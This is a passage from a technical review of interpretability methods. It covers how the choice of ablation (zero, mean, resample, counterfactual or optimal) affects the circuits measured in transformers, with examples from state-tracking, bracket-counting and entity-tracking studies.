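The same heads can also score very differently when isolated and when knocked out. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that a small Llama model uses to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text, and found a circuit of about 63 of the model's 512 heads. The model retained 81% of its accuracy when only those heads were left intact and the others were mean-ablated, and lost 53% when those heads were knocked out. With an equal number of random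 heads from outside the circuit, it retained 43% when they were isolated but lost only 14% when they were knocked out.

Nur'aini and colleagues attribute the 43% to redundancy and self-repair, but guessing could explain it just as well. The task has three labels, so a model that was right 70% of the time would retain 48% of its accuracy if it resorted to guessing. Isolation scores for classification tasks mean little without this guessing baseline.

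### Self-repair

In the two-copy model, the second copy does the same thing whether or not the first is present. In self-repair, by contrast, later components change what they do after an ablation and offset part of the damage.

In 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild* described an early case of compensation in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads normally copy the correct name to the output. When the team ablated them, other heads that don't usually copy the name began to do so. In 2023, *The Hydra Effect*, by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, found that ablating one attention layer of a language model made another layer compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and could have led a model to learn backups.

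Some of the repair comes from components that stop opposing the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how much each later head contributed to the logit difference before the ablation ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$), and defined the head's share of the repair as

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

After the loss of the three name movers, two heads that normally push against the copied name accounted for 39% of the repair.

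Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from this one task to general text. They resampled individual heads in several models and compared two numbers. The direct effect is what a head itself adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing downstream responds, removing the head should lower the logit by that amount, so they define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

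If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head. Part of the effect came from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. If the scaling factor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, then

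$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, $S/S'$, is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they warn against treating the figure as precise.

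This kind of repair depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio $S/S'$ exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even when the head had been helping. Zero ablation can therefore make a late component look less important than it is.

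Rushing and Nanda argue that a partial reduction in components' measured effects shouldn't change which ones a circuit search keeps, because a few components matter far more than the rest. They expect errors mainly among borderline components. This reasoning is weaker for a distributed circuit, where many nodes may have effects close to the threshold.

Their measure is also of little use for studying intermediate states, because only the final node of the eight-action scan writes the answer directly. The other 14 nodes have no direct effect for later components to repair.

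Researchers have not settled why self-repair happens. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is finished. If that signal is missing, they suggest, a later head does the job. The 2022 experiment replaced the name movers' outputs with averages that still indicated that a head was outputting a name, and the backups still took over. A signal that was the same for every name would have survived the averaging, so the backups must respond to something that varies with the name.

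*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examines how models recover from damaged inputs. To see whether this recovery depends on particular heads, it ablates four, six or all eight heads of a layer together. It calls the method mean ablation, but it averages within the current input, by making each ablated head attend equally to every position so far. This is a poor way to remove state information, because such a head can still supply the count of flips that Liu and colleagues' parity solution needs.

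### Scoring edges between positions

If we treat each position separately, even GPT-2 small has too many edges to ablate one by one. Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which Haklay and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge.

For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ at the same position, PEAP uses the same score as ordinary edge attribution patching:

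$$g(e) = (z^*_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M(x)$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original input, $z^*_u$ is its output on the counterfactual input, and $\nabla_v M(x)$ is the slope of the metric with respect to the input of $v$. The score estimates how much the metric would change if the experimenter patched that edge alone.

An attention head also carries information from an earlier position $t'$ to its own position $t$. To score this connection, PEAP replaces the value vector at $t'$, recomputes the head's output at $t$, and multiplies the change by the slope of the metric with respect to that output. In the notation used earlier for attention, this gives

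$$g(e) = A_{t,t'}\left[W_O\,(v^*_{t'} - v_{t'})\right]^\top \nabla_{z_t} M(x)$$

so a value edge scores zero if the head pays no attention to $t'$. PEAP scores keys and queries separately. Replacing either one changes how well $t$ matches $t'$, so PEAP recomputes the attention weights before measuring the change in the head's output.

To build a circuit, the algorithm starts from the output at the last position. It repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. When the circuit reaches the chosen size, the algorithm removes any node without a path back to the input.

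PEAP scores each edge as if all the other edges kept their clean values. It can therefore miss redundant copies even though it distinguishes positions, just as ordinary edge attribution patching missed both heads of the OR gate.

### Aligning examples of different lengths

Averaging scores over examples requires a way to match their positions. Haklay and colleagues use a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that covers every token. The subject span might be "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "Black Plague" in another sentence. The schema treats the tokens of "Black Plague" as one position. For each pair of spans, the method adds up the scores of all edges between them in each example, then averages the totals over the dataset.

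Haklay and colleagues wrote some schemas by hand and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others. In one version, they also told Claude which tokens most influenced the model under study. They counted a schema's application to an example as valid if every span appeared in order and every token belonged to exactly one span. For one form of the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, three attempts without the token information gave valid results on 48%, 92% and 89% of examples. The main results use the best of three attempts for each task.

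They tested the circuits on the name task, the year-completion task and a test of gender bias in pronouns, each with GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B or both. For each circuit size, they measured how often the circuit's top prediction matched the full model's. As in the earlier result on the year task, position-specific circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than position-blind ones. Schemas that used the extra information did about as well as the handwritten schemas.

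Haklay and colleagues considered circuit size when they chose the replacement value for the pronoun task. A sentence has several natural counterfactuals, and each would isolate only part of the mechanism, so they used an average over 16 examples covering all four combinations of pronoun and stereotype. They had selected sentences on which Llama gives the biased answer, but some small circuits preferred the correct one. The preference shifted to the biased answer as the circuits grew.

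### What pooling over positions hides

Cancellation, one of the two pooling errors described earlier, can be extreme. In Haklay and colleagues' illustration, an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another ranks below an edge with scores of 1 and 3. The other error, overrating edges with slight effects at many positions, distorts the ranking about as much in practice. The team ranked edges for the name task in GPT-2 small by total absolute score and by highest score at any position. The top 1% differed by 17.5% between the two rankings, compared with 3.6% between different subsets of the data.

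Position-blind circuits also include components at positions where they are idle, meaning they do nothing for the answer, because a chosen edge has to appear at every position. In the eight-action scan, listing one component per stage gives four components. Including each of them at all eight positions gives 32 nodes, 17 of them idle. With 64 actions, the list has seven components and the position-blind circuit has 448 nodes, 321 of them idle. Some of PEAP's advantage must come from leaving out the positions where a component is idle.

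Schemas still pool scores within each span, so those scores can cancel. Treating a whole sequence of swaps as one span would hide the scan completely, so each action needs its own span.

Averaging over sequences of different lengths can also hide which blocks matter. The final answer uses the layer 1 blocks at positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 when there are eight actions, and those at positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 when there are seven. Averaging the two groups position by position would make every layer 1 block look useful about half the time. Counting positions back from the end would line up the useful blocks, but an experimenter would need to know or guess the algorithm to choose that numbering.

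## What does patching show in models trained to track state?

Aligning positions is easier when every sequence has the same length, as in the training data of Li and colleagues. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three objects (the group S3, with six possible orders) and did the same for five objects (S5, with 120). They then trained language models to output the current order after every rearrangement. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on general text, but they also trained GPT-2 models, larger Pythia models and models that started from random weights.

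### Two mechanisms from the same training data

The patching results matched an associative scan in some of the trained models and, in others, what Li and colleagues call the parity-associative algorithm, which computes parity first and the rest of the state by a scan. Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models usually learned the associative scan when training started from pretrained weights and the parity-associative algorithm when it started from random ones, and model size made little difference. Two researchers could therefore train the same architecture on the same sequences, use the same ablation and still find different circuits.

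Other evidence supports the division. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the final state from the last position after each layer. In parity-associative models for three objects, the probe gave the right order a probability of about one third after roughly the second layer, as expected if the vector held only the parity, since three of the six orders share each parity. These models also had early heads that attended mostly to odd actions. The two clearest heads did so at 90% and 86% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the scan models exceeded 6%.

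In the scan models, the strongest attention weights formed a tree, with each layer attending further back than the one before. The tree had redundant and crossing edges, and Li and colleagues suspect that it was several overlapping trees, some of which were used for the outputs at earlier positions. They also caution that a pattern matching the one an algorithm predicts is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model uses that algorithm.

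### Prefixes, suffixes and single positions

The main test is prefix patching, which changes the first action of a sequence, runs the model on the changed sequence, and restores one layer's original activations at every position from the start up to $t$. Repeating this for every layer and every $t$ maps where the effect of the first action has reached.

Each candidate algorithm predicts a different patching result. If the model handled one action per layer, the shortest prefix that restores the answer would grow by one position per layer. If it processed all the actions in parallel in a fixed number of layers, only a prefix that included the last position would work after those layers. If it used a scan, the required prefix would roughly double in length with each layer. Li and colleagues found the doubling pattern and no sign of the one-action-per-layer pattern. They found the fully parallel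 pattern only for parity.

They also ablated with zeros. In suffix deletion, they zeroed every vector from position $t$ through the second-to-last. They kept the last position because it holds the accumulated result, and replacing it almost always destroys the answer. In window deletion, they zeroed a short run of positions, which is a single position in the published maps. They could delete longer suffixes without harm in deeper layers, where the individual positions that mattered were also further apart.

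All three maps fit a scan, yet they look quite different. Applied to the eight-action scan from earlier, with its position markers left intact, the tests would give:

| Stage | Shortest prefix that restores the answer | Longest suffix one can delete, sparing the last position | Single positions whose deletion breaks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | None | 0 to 7 |
| After layer 1 | 0 to 1 | 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
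| After layer 2 | 0 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 3, 7 |
| After layer 3 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 | 7 |

Only the last column lists the nodes that feed the answer. A long prefix in the second column doesn't mean every node in it matters. After layer 2, for example, restoring position 3 alone would do as well as restoring positions 0 to 3, because the vector there carries the edited action into the answer. Measuring the circuit by the shaded area of a prefix map would overstate its size in the deeper layers.

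These tests differ in more than the values they insert. Prefix patching inserts values from a paired sequence into a damaged run to restore it, and covers a stretch of positions from the start. The deletion tests insert zeros into a clean run to damage it, and cover either a stretch of positions at the end or a single position. Any of these choices could cause a difference between two of the maps.

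The scores differ too. For substitution, Li and colleagues divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences, as described earlier. For deletion, they use

$$\mathrm{NLD}_{\text{del}} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x;\, h \leftarrow 0)}{\mathrm{LD}(x)}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean sequence and −4 on the corrupted one. If intervening on a node leaves the two answers equally likely, the node scores 0.5 under substitution and 1 under deletion. A threshold of 0.7 would keep the node under deletion but drop it under substitution.

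Li and colleagues also could not have obtained their suffix map by substituting values from the same pairs. When only the first action differs, every later position has the same input vector in both runs. A suffix test with paired values therefore needs pairs that differ in later actions.

Zeroing may also have different side effects in the two model families. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token at the input, so zeroing the residual stream removes the position along with the state. Pythia applies position inside each attention head by rotating queries and keys, so a zeroed vector still gets the rotation for its place in the sequence. Zeroing could therefore make more positions look necessary in GPT-2 than in Pythia even if both ran the same scan. Testing this would require comparing zeroing with substituting per-position means, which Li and colleagues did not do.

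### Pairs that hide the parity computation

The choice of pairs shows the clearest effect of a replacement value in this study. Both sequences in a pair have the same actions after the first, so their final states share a parity exactly when their first actions do. Li and colleagues split the pairs by whether these parities matched and drew a prefix map for each group.

In scan models, the maps looked the same whether the paired sequences had the same final parity or opposite parity. In parity-associative models, pairs with the same final parity gave a doubling pattern like that of scan models, with no trace of a separate parity computation. Pairs with opposite parity gave a different map, which showed that the model computed parity at all positions roughly in parallel, around layers 3 to 5. When Li and colleagues restored a prefix before those layers, the answer had the right parity, but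 restoring it afterwards gave the wrong parity because the last position already held the parity of the corrupted sequence.

If the first actions in a pair have the same parity, the states at every later position also have the same parity. A circuit search that used only such pairs would therefore leave out the parity computation, no matter how low its threshold was.

When the clean and corrupted sequences have opposite parities, patching can also produce an answer that is right for neither. Li and colleagues found that the parity-associative models for three objects group the six orders into three clusters, each with one even and one odd order. In one possible grouping, 123 goes with 213, 312 with 132, and 231 with 321. Suppose the clean sequence ends in 123 and the corrupted one in 132. Restoring a long enough prefix in a middle layer supplies the clean sequence's cluster but leaves the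 corrupted sequence's odd parity, so the model should answer 213. The logit difference compares only 123 with 132, so this wrong answer could look like a partial recovery.

Averaging over both kinds of pair also makes the map harder to interpret. Li and colleagues expect the averaged map to have a region where the score is about 50%. From that map alone, an experimenter couldn't tell whether restoring the prefix half-worked on every pair or worked fully on half of them.

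How visible each part of the computation is depends on the mix of pairs, and for three objects one can count the cases. For any final state, five others are possible. Two differ from it only in cluster, one only in parity, and two in both. If the replacement first action is equally likely to be any of the other five, a node that carries only the final parity or only the final cluster would change the answer in the following shares of pairs:

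| Pairs used | Node carrying parity | Node carrying cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Same parity | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite parity | 1 | 2/3 |
| All | 3/5 | 4/5 |

These figures come from counting the orders, not from an experiment. Using only opposite-parity pairs also weights the two parts unequally. At a threshold of 0.7, a search with all pairs would keep the cluster node and drop the parity node, and a search with only opposite-parity pairs would do the reverse.

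An experimenter can match pairs by parity before looking inside the model, but matching them by cluster is harder. Li and colleagues did not see the same orders cluster together consistently across trained models, so an experimenter would have to work out for each model which pairs change parity but not cluster. The results for five objects were more complicated. One model had four clusters, which depended on where the first object ended up, and three directions did not fully describe the state.

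### The centre of the prism

Li and colleagues plotted the late-layer vectors of parity-associative models for three objects. The six possible orders lay at the corners of a triangular prism, with the even orders on one triangular face and the odd orders on the other. The two orders on each edge joining these faces formed a cluster.

If all six orders are equally common, the mean vector lies at the centre of this prism, which doesn't correspond to any state. This is an inference from the published geometry, since Li and colleagues did not test mean ablation. In the last layer, using the mean vector might be harmless, because the output map is linear apart from layer normalisation and the centre could give all six answers similar scores. An earlier layer that has to combine two blocks may not be able to use this vector, as with the centre of the circle of rotations.

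Averaging over only part of the data would give a different point. The mean of the even orders is the centre of one face of the prism. It preserves parity but removes the cluster, so using it would hide the parity computation, just as same-parity pairs do. Averaging the two orders in a cluster instead removes parity and preserves the cluster. Resampling always inserts a corner of the prism. The position of the zero vector relative to the prism is unknown.

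### Writing the state out as text

The models in that study output the state at every position but never read it back, since the next input is always another action. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied models that do read it back. They trained GPT-2-style transformers to process a list of actions using a form of chain of thought, writing each intermediate state as a token before working out the next. Their main task was A5, the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. Because every state is even, a parity shortcut would not help.

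To find the components that compute a given step, they drew a prompt and a second prompt with a different correct next state, then replaced one MLP or attention head at one position with its value from the second prompt. This is resample ablation with the restriction that the answer must change. The score averages two relative changes in probability:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac12\left[\frac{P^*(q') - P(q')}{P(q')} + \frac{P(q) - P^*(q)}{P^*(q)}\right]$$

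Here $q$ is the correct state for the original prompt, $q'$ is the correct state for the second prompt, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the replacement.

The circuit was small and hardly changed from step to step. It consisted mainly of the first MLP at the position of the current action and the late MLPs at the last position. The final MLP accounted for 72% of the late MLPs' increase in the correct state's logit. Zhang and colleagues matched 90% of the final MLP's neurons to particular states, although their criterion for a match was loose.

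Replacing individual attention heads had little effect in this test, even though only attention can bring the current action from its earlier position to the last one. Zhang and colleagues found heads that attend from the last position to the current action. When they blocked attention to the action's position, a probe's accuracy at reading the action from the middle and later layers fell from above 90% to nearly zero, so the model evidently needs this connection. Several heads may carry the same action, as in the earlier example of two copies. Replacing them together would test this.

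The score could also contribute, because it divides by probabilities that may be tiny. If a replacement raises $P(q')$ from 0.0001 to 0.01, that term alone adds 49.5 to the score, while halving $P(q)$ from 0.98 to 0.49 adds only 0.5. The late MLPs write directly to the output and could dominate such a ranking even if replacing the heads makes the right answer much less likely.

Zhang and colleagues also put wrong states into the written text. A wrong state immediately before the one to be predicted cut accuracy to 1.7%, about the rate of guessing among 60 states, but a wrong state earlier in the list made almost no difference. The model therefore relied on the latest written state and the current action at each step.

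Writing out the state makes the circuit smaller for a single output token, but not for the whole text. In an ideal scan over 64 actions, all 127 nodes affect the final answer. With written states, each step needs only three nodes: the action, the previous state and the result. But combining 64 actions takes 63 products however they are grouped, so the actions and products across the whole text still total 127 nodes, not counting copies. The computation is now spread across the tokens, and an experimenter who patches one step while holding the earlier text fixed will miss most of it.

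For the same reason, an early action would look irrelevant if the two prompts differed only in that action and kept the same written states. If the experimenter let the model rewrite the states after the change, the same action would affect every later state. Patching studies of chain of thought need to report whether they kept the written states fixed or let the model rewrite them.

The saving also depends on whether the model was trained on text containing errors. Zhang and colleagues trained another model on data that included wrong previous states, which raised accuracy on such errors from 1.7% to 89.6%. This model appeared to recover the correct state from activations at an earlier position. When they blocked attention to that position in the last layer, the accuracy of a probe for the correct next state fell from above 90% to nearly zero, whereas the same block had little effect on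 the model trained without errors. This extra route might appear unused in a test on correct text, but a test on corrupted text would add it to the circuit.

Training on text that leaves out some states has a similar result. Probes could read the next three states in these models, and the later ones became readable in deeper layers. Suppressing the next state made the one after it unreadable too, which suggests that the model worked through the missing steps in successive layers. More of the circuit is therefore inside the model when the text records fewer states.

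### Counting brackets without replacing anything

To close the right number of brackets, a model has to track how many are still open, which is a simpler kind of state. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models lines of code that needed between one and four closing brackets. The models' vocabularies have a single token for each number of closing brackets, so a correct answer takes one token. All seven models were always right with one or two brackets, but the GPT-2 models were never right with four.

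Rai and colleagues identified components without ablation, by projecting the output of each head or MLP neuron at the last position directly onto the vocabulary. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if the correct token scored at least as high as the other three bracket tokens. In CodeLlama-7b, one head out of 1,024 was correct almost every time for all four bracket counts, better than the full model's average of 96%. Another 27 heads reached 70% accuracy on one count only, and six did so on two. The MLPs had hundreds of similarly specialised neurons.

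This method finds components that write the answer. It can't find the ones at earlier positions that count the brackets, because they affect the output only through later components, so it would miss part of a distributed circuit and make it look too small. It could also list more answer-writing components than the model needs. Most of the components promoted wrong tokens along with the right one, and Rai and colleagues conclude that the prediction comes from the sum of many unselective contributions. Removing any single component might therefore have little effect on the prediction.

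They did intervene in the other direction, multiplying the outputs of the most reliable components by 1.1 to 2, which raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100%. This shows that those components can produce the right answer if strengthened, but not that the unmodified model depends on them.

Within each bracket count, these prompts differ only in a three-digit number. Mean ablation over the three-bracket prompts would therefore preserve the information that three brackets are open, and applying it to every counting component might not change the answer. Resampling within the same set would have the same problem. Mixing prompts with all four bracket counts would remove the information, but each extra bracket lengthens the prompt and shifts the later positions.

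### Boxes whose contents change

Two studies from 2026 used pretrained models and ordinary sentences. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told models which objects were in seven boxes and which were then added, removed or moved, and asked what one box contained.

The models Tang and colleagues studied didn't seem to keep a running record of the boxes' contents. Probes on CodeLlama-13B's last token before the answer could tell whether a mentioned object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Probes for where each object was, across all the boxes, stayed below 30%. Earlier states of the queried box also didn't become readable in earlier layers than the final state. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant sentences in parallel once they reach the question. They suggest that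 the permutation models work differently because the sentences in the box task name the objects, so a model can retrieve a name without composing a series of states.

To find the heads that handle "put", Tang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces a component's output only along a chosen route to later components. They took the replacement values from a sentence with the same boxes and operations but entirely different objects. They then tested the resulting circuit by mean-ablating the heads outside it. The search found 33 heads in Gemma-2-2B, but they had to expand the circuit to 41 heads to reach 90% of the model's accuracy.

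This is one of the few cases in which a state-tracking circuit visibly grew under a second test. The eight extra heads can't be attributed to mean ablation alone, because the search damaged single paths in an intact model and stopped at a bend in the ranked scores, while the evaluation removed many heads at once and set an accuracy target.

Tang and colleagues think that three of their four groups of heads pass on the object's position in the list, and the fourth retrieves its name. But the paired sentences keep every object's position the same and change only its name, so patching a head that carried only position should have no effect. Either the heads in those three groups also carry something that varies with the objects, or their scores in the search don't reflect the role that Tang and colleagues assign to them.

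A separate experiment by Tang and colleagues supports the role of place more directly. They shuffled the sentences and changed the objects, then patched the last token. When they patched the middle layers, the model named the object that the original input had at the place indicated by the shuffled version. As with parity, changing a different property of the input revealed a different part of the computation.

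Removal was harder to study because a correct answer depends on an object's absence, and many natural edits produce nonsense, such as removing something that was never there. Patching the whole "remove" sentence from a rearranged example redirected the removal at most about 15% of the time. Tang and colleagues had more success when they trained probes to detect a "removed" label and erased the directions those probes used. Erasing these directions at the object's name made the model mention the object again. Erasing the label at the box number had no effect, even though the probes were more accurate there.

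The label's location suggests that the model marks an object as removed without regard to the box. If so, the model should also make the mistake of dropping an object when told to remove it from a box that doesn't contain it. CodeLlama-13B did this in 84% of such cases. Patching between ordinary examples would probably not reveal the mistake, because each object in the original dataset appears in only one box, so removing it everywhere gives the right answer.

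### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used three boxes and a single swap. In one prompt, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model has to say what R contains. Here too, the models appear to retrieve the answer at the end. They seem to leave the original descriptions as they are and, when asked about Box R, use the swap to look up the object first listed for Box S.

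They searched for heads by path patching from prompts with randomised box contents. They kept a fixed number of heads in each of five groups, 145 in total, then removed those that contributed less than 1% under mean ablation. To evaluate the remaining heads, they mean-ablated all the others.

| Model | Heads kept | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, circuit | Share of the full model's logit margin |
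|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 31% |
| Gemma-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 79% |
| Llama-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 276% |
| Llama-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 78% |

An answer counts as accurate if the right object outscores the other two, so guessing gives 33%. Random sets of heads of the same size scored between 34% and 38%. The last column, calculated from the average margins that Oh and Demberg report, shows how much the choice of metric matters. The Gemma-9B circuit usually picks the right object, but by less than a third of the original margin. Three of the four circuits would count as too small if the criterion were 80% of the original margin. The Llama-3B circuit has a larger margin than the full model, perhaps because the ablation removed heads that oppose the right answer.

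In Gemma-9B, pruning removed the whole group of heads that were supposed to link each box to its object. Oh and Demberg suggest that the information was already in the residual stream, which their ablation leaves in place. The ablation also leaves the MLPs intact, so the 38 heads are enough only with all the MLPs running, and the count would probably rise if the test covered the MLPs too.

The choice of average may also hide a head, as it could with the brackets. Every prompt in the basic task contains a swap, so the circuit would leave out a head that only signals the presence of a swap, in the same way each time. Including prompts without a swap in the average could restore that head to the circuit. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their circuits may also lack backup components.

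They did vary the pairs when they examined what the heads do. In one set, the paired prompt had different objects but listed the boxes in the same order. In the other, it also listed the boxes in a different order, so the answer came from a different position. They patched only the attention patterns of each group of heads. For one group in Gemma-9B, patterns from the first kind of pair raised the logit of the paired prompt's object by 0.26, while patterns from the second kind raised the logit of the object at the new position by 6.79. If they had used only the first kind, they could have wrongly concluded that the heads that determine which position the model attends to were unimportant.

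### Four ablations on one task

None of these five studies applies zero, mean, resample and counterfactual ablation to the same nodes of one model. Li and colleagues come closest, using both zeros and paired values, but they apply them at different positions. It is therefore still unknown how much the choice of ablation method changes the measured size of a trained state-tracking circuit.

The experiment should take a single modern GPU no more than a day. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, so a sequence with 100 positions has 1,200 residual-stream vectors after those layers. Testing each one alone with four replacements on 500 sequences would take 2.4 million short runs. Li and colleagues also show how to train models to learn either mechanism. Models that started from random weights always learned the scan after training on sequences with artificial topics, while training on parity first led them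 to the parity-associative algorithm.

Such a comparison should include pairs of both parities and edits at many positions, since changing only the first action would again miss most of the scan. If switching between same-parity and opposite-parity pairs changed the nodes kept in the parity-associative models but not in the scan models, the choice of pairs would explain the gap. A large difference between mean and resample ablation in both kinds of model would instead suggest that the gap comes from how later layers respond to an average that matches no state.

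## How much does the choice change circuits measured in language models?

Researchers have compared ablation methods more often in ordinary language models than in models trained to track state. The language-model tasks are mostly short completions, such as supplying a name, a year or a copied token, and none involves a long series of state changes.

Some comparisons of ablation methods test a finished circuit with a different ablation, which can change the circuit's score but not its number of edges. Others repeat the search with a different ablation, so the circuit can change too. Only repeated searches measure apparent size directly, and they are much rarer.

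### A published circuit under new tests

*Interpretability in the Wild* tested its circuit for the Mary-and-John task by mean-ablating everything outside it, and reported that the circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. In 2024, Miller and colleagues repeated the test while varying three choices:

| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Heads outside the circuit | Edges outside the circuit | Higher |
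| Replacement value | Average over sentences with three different names | Value from one such sentence | Lower |
| Token positions | Only those the circuit specifies | No distinction between positions | Lower |

The drop from using a single sentence was statistically significant when they ablated heads, but not when they ablated edges.

The higher score from ablating edges is surprising because this method should remove more of the model. Ablating the heads outside the circuit leaves all the connections between the circuit's own heads intact, while ablating edges also cuts any of those connections that the circuit doesn't list. Some of these unlisted connections presumably push the model away from the correct name.

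When the test ablated edges and distinguished positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because this version of the test is the closest to what the circuit's discoverers claimed. Lowering the score to 100% would require adding components that oppose the answer, so a larger circuit could score lower and match the model better.

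The score also depended on the number of sentences in the average. The original test used about seven per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more. This fits the gap between averages and single sentences. If the sentences are independent, an average over seven has a seventh of the variance of a single value, so a mean from a small sample behaves like something between a single replacement and the true mean.

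Scores also varied widely between prompts. They were higher when the repeated name came first than when it came second, and the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model barely prefers one name, because the score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. If the circuit's difference is 2 and the full model's is 0.01, the score is 20,000%.

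None of this changes the number of heads in the published circuit. However, a team that required 85% would have accepted the circuit under the original test but might have kept adding heads under a harsher one. Miller and colleagues similarly write that other methods might have led the circuit's discoverers to include different edges.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits, including the one for the Python documentation task described earlier. When they ablated edges, this circuit scored much better with averages than with values from another prompt. Its discoverers had listed the token positions at which each head matters but had not used those positions in their own evaluation. When Miller and colleagues used them, the scores were low, and they concluded that the heads also contribute significantly at positions outside the list. This result bears most directly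 on distributed circuits, because it shows that a set of heads can pass a test but fail it when restricted to particular positions.

The other circuit comes from a study of how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model left its accuracy near 33%, the rate for guessing among three sports. Replacing everything with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because the inserted values pointed to the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% with these values, but scored far higher with averages. The study aimed to find where the model recalls the sport, not everything needed to answer, so the 0% doesn't refute it. But as with the sentiment circuit, the score has to be compared with a baseline, and here the baseline depends on the replacement value.

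### Searching again with each ablation

Li and Janson ran new searches under four ablations in GPT-2 small, on the name task and the year-completion task. Each search looks for the set of edges $C$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\left(M_C(X),\, M(X)\right) + \mathcal{R}(C)$$

where $M_C$ is the model with every edge outside $C$ ablated, $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty that grows with the number of edges. The penalty is somewhat stronger for edges at components with few other connections, so the search prefers circuits that pass through fewer components.

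For this they introduced a method called Uniform Gradient Sampling. It gives each edge a probability of belonging to the circuit. On each run, it keeps some edges, ablates others, and sets a few to a random mixture

$$\alpha\, A(x) + (1-\alpha)\, a$$

of the original value $A(x)$ and the replacement $a$. The gradient with respect to $\alpha$ estimates whether keeping the edge would lower the loss, and the method adjusts the edge's probability to match. After training, nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and the circuit consists of the edges above 0.5.

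For optimal ablation, the method trains the constants and the probabilities together. ACDC can't do this in practice because the best constants depend on which other edges the circuit contains, so it would have to optimise the constants again for every edge it tests.

Li and Janson report that the best 1,000-edge circuit for the name task under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual patching, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. They report larger gaps for smaller circuits. Optimal ablation had a lower loss than mean ablation even though it used one constant per component for all positions after the first, while mean ablation used a separate value for each position in the shorter part of the prompts.

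Part of this result follows from the definitions. For any fixed circuit, the best set of constants can't do worse than means or independent resamples, by the same argument as for a single component, so the same is true for the best circuit of each size. The argument assumes a separate constant at each position, so it doesn't strictly cover the version that Li and Janson ran. It also doesn't cover counterfactual patching, where the 32% advantage is an empirical result.

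To check that the constants don't produce the right answers by themselves, Li and Janson compared the circuits they found with random circuits of 400 to 500 edges for names and 200 to 300 for years. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model.

| Task | Circuit | Optimal | Counterfactual | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | From the search | 0.176 | 0.191 | 0.264 | 1.779 |
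| Names | Random | 2.723 | 4.264 | 4.529 | 6.527 |
| Years | From the search | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.056 |
| Years | Random | 0.900 | 1.785 | 1.010 | 2.109 |

Good constants also lower the loss of random circuits, but it remains at least 15 times as high as that of the circuits found by the search. This is decent evidence that the constants don't create the behaviour on their own, though they could still replace a few useful edges in a circuit that already produces most of it.

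The advantage of optimal ablation is also smaller in the table than in the results at 1,000 edges. Its loss on names is only 8% below that of counterfactual patching, and on years counterfactual patching does better. Li and Janson trained the constants for only 200 batches in this check, versus 10,000 in the main experiments, so the losses for optimal ablation are probably too high.

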